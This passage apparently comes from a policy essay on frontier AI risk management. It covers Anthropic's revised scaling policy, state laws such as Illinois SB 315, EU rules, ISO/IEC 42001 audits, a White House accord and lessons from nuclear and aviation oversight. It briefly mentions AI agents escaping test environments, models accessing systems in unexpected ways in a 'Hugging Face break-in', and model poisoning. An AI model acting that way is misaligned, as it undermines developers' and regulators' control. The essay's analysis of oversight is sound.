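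Anthropic's change was larger, and the company explained it at length. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
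- **Little government action:** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** Its policy pointed towards protection against the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND has called the highest level of such security "currently not possible".

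Anthropic argued that if it stopped AI development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

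Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also introduces a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Thezvi also treats the change as a matter of trust. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

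Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky conceded in the post that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They concluded that an honest policy was better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only employees use. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

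Version 3.0 moved closer to the standards in one respect and further from them in another. A Risk Report assesses how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and explains why the company decided to go ahead, which is close to what ISO means by evaluating residual risk. But in the standards, evaluation means comparing the risk with criteria the organisation has already set. Anthropic can now find that a risk exceeds what it recommends for the industry, publish that finding and continue.

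Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its safety framework that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and in November it delayed pretraining its next model. That delay depended on its leaders' judgement at the time, and they could judge differently next year. OpenAI paused its Astra model on the basis of a written threshold, so outsiders could compare its decision with a rule.

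### The case for early release and revision

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had already defended this way of developing policy in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argued that companies should treat risk policies like early versions of a product, publishing them before they are ready, finding the faults and continuing to improve them.

He begins with how AI differs from mature industries. Reactor assessments focus on core damage, and drug trials on health effects that researchers choose beforehand. AI could cause harm in many ways, some of them speculative, so nobody can simply copy those methods. This is a good explanation for weak risk estimates, but it doesn't explain why seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not mention internal audits. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised without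 needing a risk estimate.

Karnofsky argues that solid evidence about dangerous models may not arrive until those models exist. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that the problem is worse than he described, because the company's evidence was still ambiguous after the models existed. This ambiguity is a reason not to wait for certainty, but it also makes learning from experience harder, since a company can't correct a threshold if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

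Karnofsky says that mature risk management could take decades, and he considers it unrealistic to halt AI development until then, as some people propose, or to postpone regulation, as others do. But companies can start following the standards now, because ISO 31000 calls for continual improvement and for using the best available information while accounting for its limitations. A company can publish a provisional threshold with a page explaining why it chose that level and what would lead it to revise the threshold. Karnofsky would tolerate policies without such explanations, while the Oxford comparison treats their absence as one of the main faults.

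The comparison with software products is the most doubtful step. A company hears within minutes if its shopping app crashes, but if it sets its risk limit too high, nothing may happen for years, and the first clear sign of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

Safeguards are more like products in this respect, because people constantly attack them and the company can see which attacks succeed. The record since 2023 fits this distinction. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, which it began using in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers later drew on them. Companies more often weakened their commitments on limits, outside checks and when to stop.

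Finally, Karnofsky suggests that critics should pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they list and resolve open questions. Anthropic does very well on the first measure, since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the fifth version in less than five months and includes a changelog. But when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, some of their commitments became harder to check. Readers therefore learn little from counting revisions unless the company also explains what it learned and which commitments it loosened.

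Some later revisions added precision. Version 3.4 explains what it would mean for AI to double the rate of progress in AI. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an increase of about 81-fold. This definition is specific enough for outsiders to dispute, unlike Google DeepMind's "historical rates."

In the discussion of version 3.0, Karnofsky wrote that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. That is reasonable for a test or a filter, but not for a commitment to stop, whose value depends on whether it holds when stopping becomes expensive. A company could revise its tests every month but promise several months' public notice before changing the conditions under which it would stop. Employees, customers and governments would have time to object, or to stop relying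 on the promise, before the company released a model under the weaker rule.

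## Who sets the standards, checks compliance and enforces it

When xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement to "may notify", it broke no law and needed nobody's permission. A company's safety policy binds it only as long as its leaders wish, unless an outsider can check whether the company follows it and punish a breach. Most risk-management standards are also voluntary, and those that gain force usually get it from a legislature, a court, an insurer or a customer.

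### How voluntary guidance gains force

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California's SB 53 has a similar requirement. A developer could comply by describing a very modest approach.

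But the Illinois Act also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If a company adopts the Berkeley advice to reassess risks at least once a year, the advice becomes a legal duty, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out. A developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, even though it ran more tests than a rival that complied by promising and running only three. The Act does require a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

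Illinois can designate a federal guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's own rules. A developer that chooses this route violates the Act if it fails to meet the guidance. The document must require independent audits, and its incident-reporting rules must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. The October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies would probably not qualify, because they are voluntary and set no deadlines. Texas offers a narrower option, a defence for a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

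In Europe, companies usually show compliance through a **presumption of conformity**. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements. Most manufacturers prefer the standard because following it costs less than defending another method to a regulator.

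Courts can use a standard as evidence of **due care**, the precautions a reasonable company would take. The National Law Review expects the October practices to become such a benchmark. But following common practice does not guarantee protection from liability. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court held the owner liable in 1932 because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that did only what its competitors did could be held liable for the same reason.

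Londono (2026) notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public commitment, and that audits may help courts tell negligence from an accident.

Insurers and customers can require companies to follow standards without a new law. An insurer can ask about the standards in its questionnaire and charge more if the answers are poor. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters could write them into its contract with the software firm. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois Act will change vendor contracts and the checks buyers make before purchasing, even though it covers only a few developers.

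Pressure from insurers and customers works better for ordinary risks than for catastrophic ones. An insurer whose policy pays at most $200 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. A hospital buying an AI tool cares whether it gets doses right, but has little reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model can help design a pathogen.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

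A company that wants to show customers it manages AI responsibly can have an outside body certify it against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors read policies, interview staff and check a sample of records. They look for named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and evidence that the company corrects its mistakes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

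The certificate shows that a management process existed and that the sampled parts worked as described. This is useful because most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention internal audits. Certification also gives an auditor a reason to ask who can suspend a model and when that person last did so.

The certificate does not show that any model is safe. Auditors check the company's management system and don't have to run the model. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own risk criteria. If its board decides to tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of a regional blackout, the auditors can check that staff applied this limit, but the standard gives them no stricter figure to compare it with.

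Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In August 2026 it disclosed that one of its misuse classifiers had contained a gap for eleven months. A company can hold the certificate and still have such a gap, because the certification audit covers the management system, and finding the gap requires someone to attack the classifier.

### Rules in Europe, three American states and Washington

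The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Role of standards | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Fills the gap until a European standard exists | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
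| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developer describes how it incorporates them | Developer describes its use of outside assessors; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding, with most duties from January 2028 | As in California | Independent audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
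| NIST's framework and the October practices | Voluntary | They are the guidance | Recommended in places | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies agree to develop them together | Each company hires an auditor | None |

The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same duties. Signing does not create a full presumption of conformity, which requires an accepted European standard.

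American fines are small compared with the revenue of the companies that face them. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a $3 million fine equals about 80 minutes of revenue. The maximum European fine would be $600 million. A state investigation could still hurt the developer's reputation or give investors grounds to sue.

The three state laws cover fewer models than the EU's rules do. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Together, the three laws act as a rough national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three.

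They differ most on verification. As the law firm Akerman points out, California and New York have no clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its own framework. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit under these rules:

- **Competence:** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety.
- **Independence:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
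- **Access:** The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking.
- **Report:** The auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains material deviations and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority. A lead auditor signs it.
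- **Publication:** Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state may receive only the redacted version too.

The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, so its value depends on what the developer promised. For example, if a developer commits to filters that stop 99% of misuse attempts, the auditor can ask for the test results and find that the filters stop only 96%. The same filters might pass if the developer had promised "appropriate safeguards". The list of required contents does not include a judgment on whether the developer's thresholds are low enough to prevent a catastrophe.

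Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This benefits the public, provided that fear of lawsuits does not lead developers to hire the auditors least likely to look for problems.

At the federal level, companies have mostly made promises. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), leading developers agreed that year to outside testing and other measures, which they intended to follow until regulations covered the same issues. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It describes four layers of checking: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

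Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. The article also suggests that Congress or regulators might later turn the accord's steps into law.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.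 The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the planned controls should keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Other politicians want binding rules. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm and that independent auditors verify compliance before release, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. Australia announced in November that it would legislate mandatory standards for frontier AI, with independent evaluation and a dedicated regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a bill, a start date or a definition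 of the models covered.

By December 2023, Barrett and colleagues similarly wanted standards like their own to become mandatory for developers of large models, and to be enforced by regulators with enough authority and money.

### International standards in preparation

The main standards now being prepared seem unlikely to fill the gap on catastrophic risk soon. CEN and CENELEC are writing European standards for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and missed their original deadline of April 2025. They are also writing their own quality management standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, which focuses more on an organisation's objectives than on the safety of a particular product. The systemic risks of general-purpose models are still left to the Code of Practice.

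Singapore is promoting ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed part of a series on testing AI, as Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI* reported in April 2026. ISO's working title refers to the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. A common testing method could prevent companies from getting different results only because they ran a test differently. But a standard with that scope would not cover an agent that escapes from its test environment, and a method for measuring quality does not define how much danger is acceptable.

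China is leading a proposal for ISO/IEC guidance on responding to the risks of generative AI. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (Wang and Cao, 2026) describes it as the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Chinese officials presented it in November as a response to deepfakes and model "poisoning", which means corrupting a model by tampering with its training. Poisoning could contribute to a catastrophe if the model ran in enough power stations, but the officials did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. Experts from several countries are still helping to draft the text.

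China has nearly 400 experts registered for ISO and IEC work on AI and leads 29 projects on general AI standards. Committee members can influence a text long before countries vote on it, so a government that wants an international standard to cover catastrophic risk has to send people to the meetings.

### The proposed industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive called on 12 September for coordination on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an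 AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. By late September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not describe any enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House accord, signed days later, committed its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, but did not create an organisation to do this.

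An industry body for AI developers would need federal oversight to be as effective as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep releasing models.

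### How nuclear power and aviation are overseen

American nuclear plants have a regulator and a system of peer review. Nobody may operate a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps inspectors at every plant and can order it to shut down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own body, can neither license reactors nor order them to shut down. It sends teams of experienced operators to each plant for about two weeks, gives the plant a confidential rating and presses its managers to improve. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

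The number of emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not explain the whole decline, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was tightening its own requirements at the time. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two depend on each other. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then pressed the owner's board much harder, and the company's top executives left.

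The two systems together can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection by several weeks.

**Aviation relies on delegation.** A new type of airliner needs the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval, but the agency authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Some form of this arrangement has existed for decades, and flying became very safe during that time.

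It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. After test flights, Boeing made the software much more powerful. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told investigators that they had not known. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

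The employees who checked compliance for the FAA still worked for Boeing, which was racing to match a new Airbus. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had faced undue pressure. In 2020 Congress made it illegal to interfere with such employees and required the FAA to approve them individually. It still let the FAA delegate checks to company employees, because the agency could not easily replace their expertise.

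A developer's own safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's checkers. But the FAA could and did ground the 737 MAX, while no American state law described here requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model.

### When self-regulation has worked

The chemical industry provides a contrast to INPO. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. At first it had no compulsory outside audits or serious penalties, so weak performers could join for the reputation and change very little. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who study business and the environment, found that through the mid-1990s members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

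| Body | Power behind it | Access to members | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | NRC can close a plant | Teams visit every plant | Higher premiums, pressure from other operators, attention from the NRC |
| FINRA | Securities regulator supervises it | Can demand records | Fines or expulsion from the business |
| Responsible Care, early years | Environmental agencies, acting separately | Mostly self-reports | Very little |
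| Proposed AI body | None yet | Not announced | Not announced |

Government agencies backed INPO and FINRA, and both bodies' inspectors could see what members were doing. Nuclear operators shared a fear of an accident, and they had little to lose by helping one another because most sold electricity in separate areas. An AI company, however, can take customers from a competitor by skipping a test that the competitor runs.

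A voluntary body could still help with standards that rivals have little reason to break, such as a common format for incident reports. But deciding when a developer must stop would require an agency able to act against companies that leave the body or never join, because a company that refuses to stop can gain from the others' caution.

### Capture, delay, weak audits and small firms

Large companies may write rules that suit themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders objected for a different reason and called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Defenders of industry-written standards can reply that the developers have knowledge nobody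 else has, and that a government body can be captured too. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control.

Industry capture matters more for some decisions than others. If developers choose the file format for activity logs, the public loses little, and seats for smaller firms and outside experts would be enough protection. Public bodies should set the limit on catastrophic risk, because those seats would not be enough protection for that decision.

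Writing standards by consensus is also slow. An ISO standard often takes about three years to write and is reviewed about five years later, while AI companies can revise their frameworks within months. Documents that don't need a vote of national bodies can be finished sooner. Experts drafted the EU's Code in less than a year, and the October practices appeared about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. ISO could keep its consensus process for rules that change slowly, such as who must sign off on a risk, and leave particular tests to documents that a smaller group can update each year.

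The **supply of competent auditors** is a more immediate problem. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Bramwell (2026) likewise says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

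Accountants know how to test whether a company follows its procedures and specialists know how to attack a model, but each group has only part of the expertise. They could work together, and Illinois has given them about 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the audit requirement. But the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire someone within four weeks. In 2025, ISO and IEC published requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, though these cover auditing management systems and do not qualify anyone to judge a dangerous model.

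Competent auditors may still go easy on a client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and slightly more for other services, and it approved accounts that were badly misleading. Illinois forbids financial interests and pay that depends on the audit's result, but the Act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other work. Londono defends letting companies choose their auditors. That could work if a separate body inspected the audits and could ban a firm for a bad one, as an American board has done for the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. If the AI companies' own standards body certified the auditors, the companies would indirectly control who could audit them.

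Illinois requires the audit only for developers that have both very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses the last objection, that the paperwork would overwhelm small firms. A start-up with 40 employees, for example, is exempt. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect the number of models above the computing threshold to grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but the revenue test would still exempt smaller companies.

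For small firms, the compliance burden is more likely to come from their customers. If every hospital sends its own 200-question form, a software firm with 30 hospital clients has to write 6,000 answers. A common standard could let the firm answer once, pass on the model developer's audit summary and spend the saved time testing its own product.
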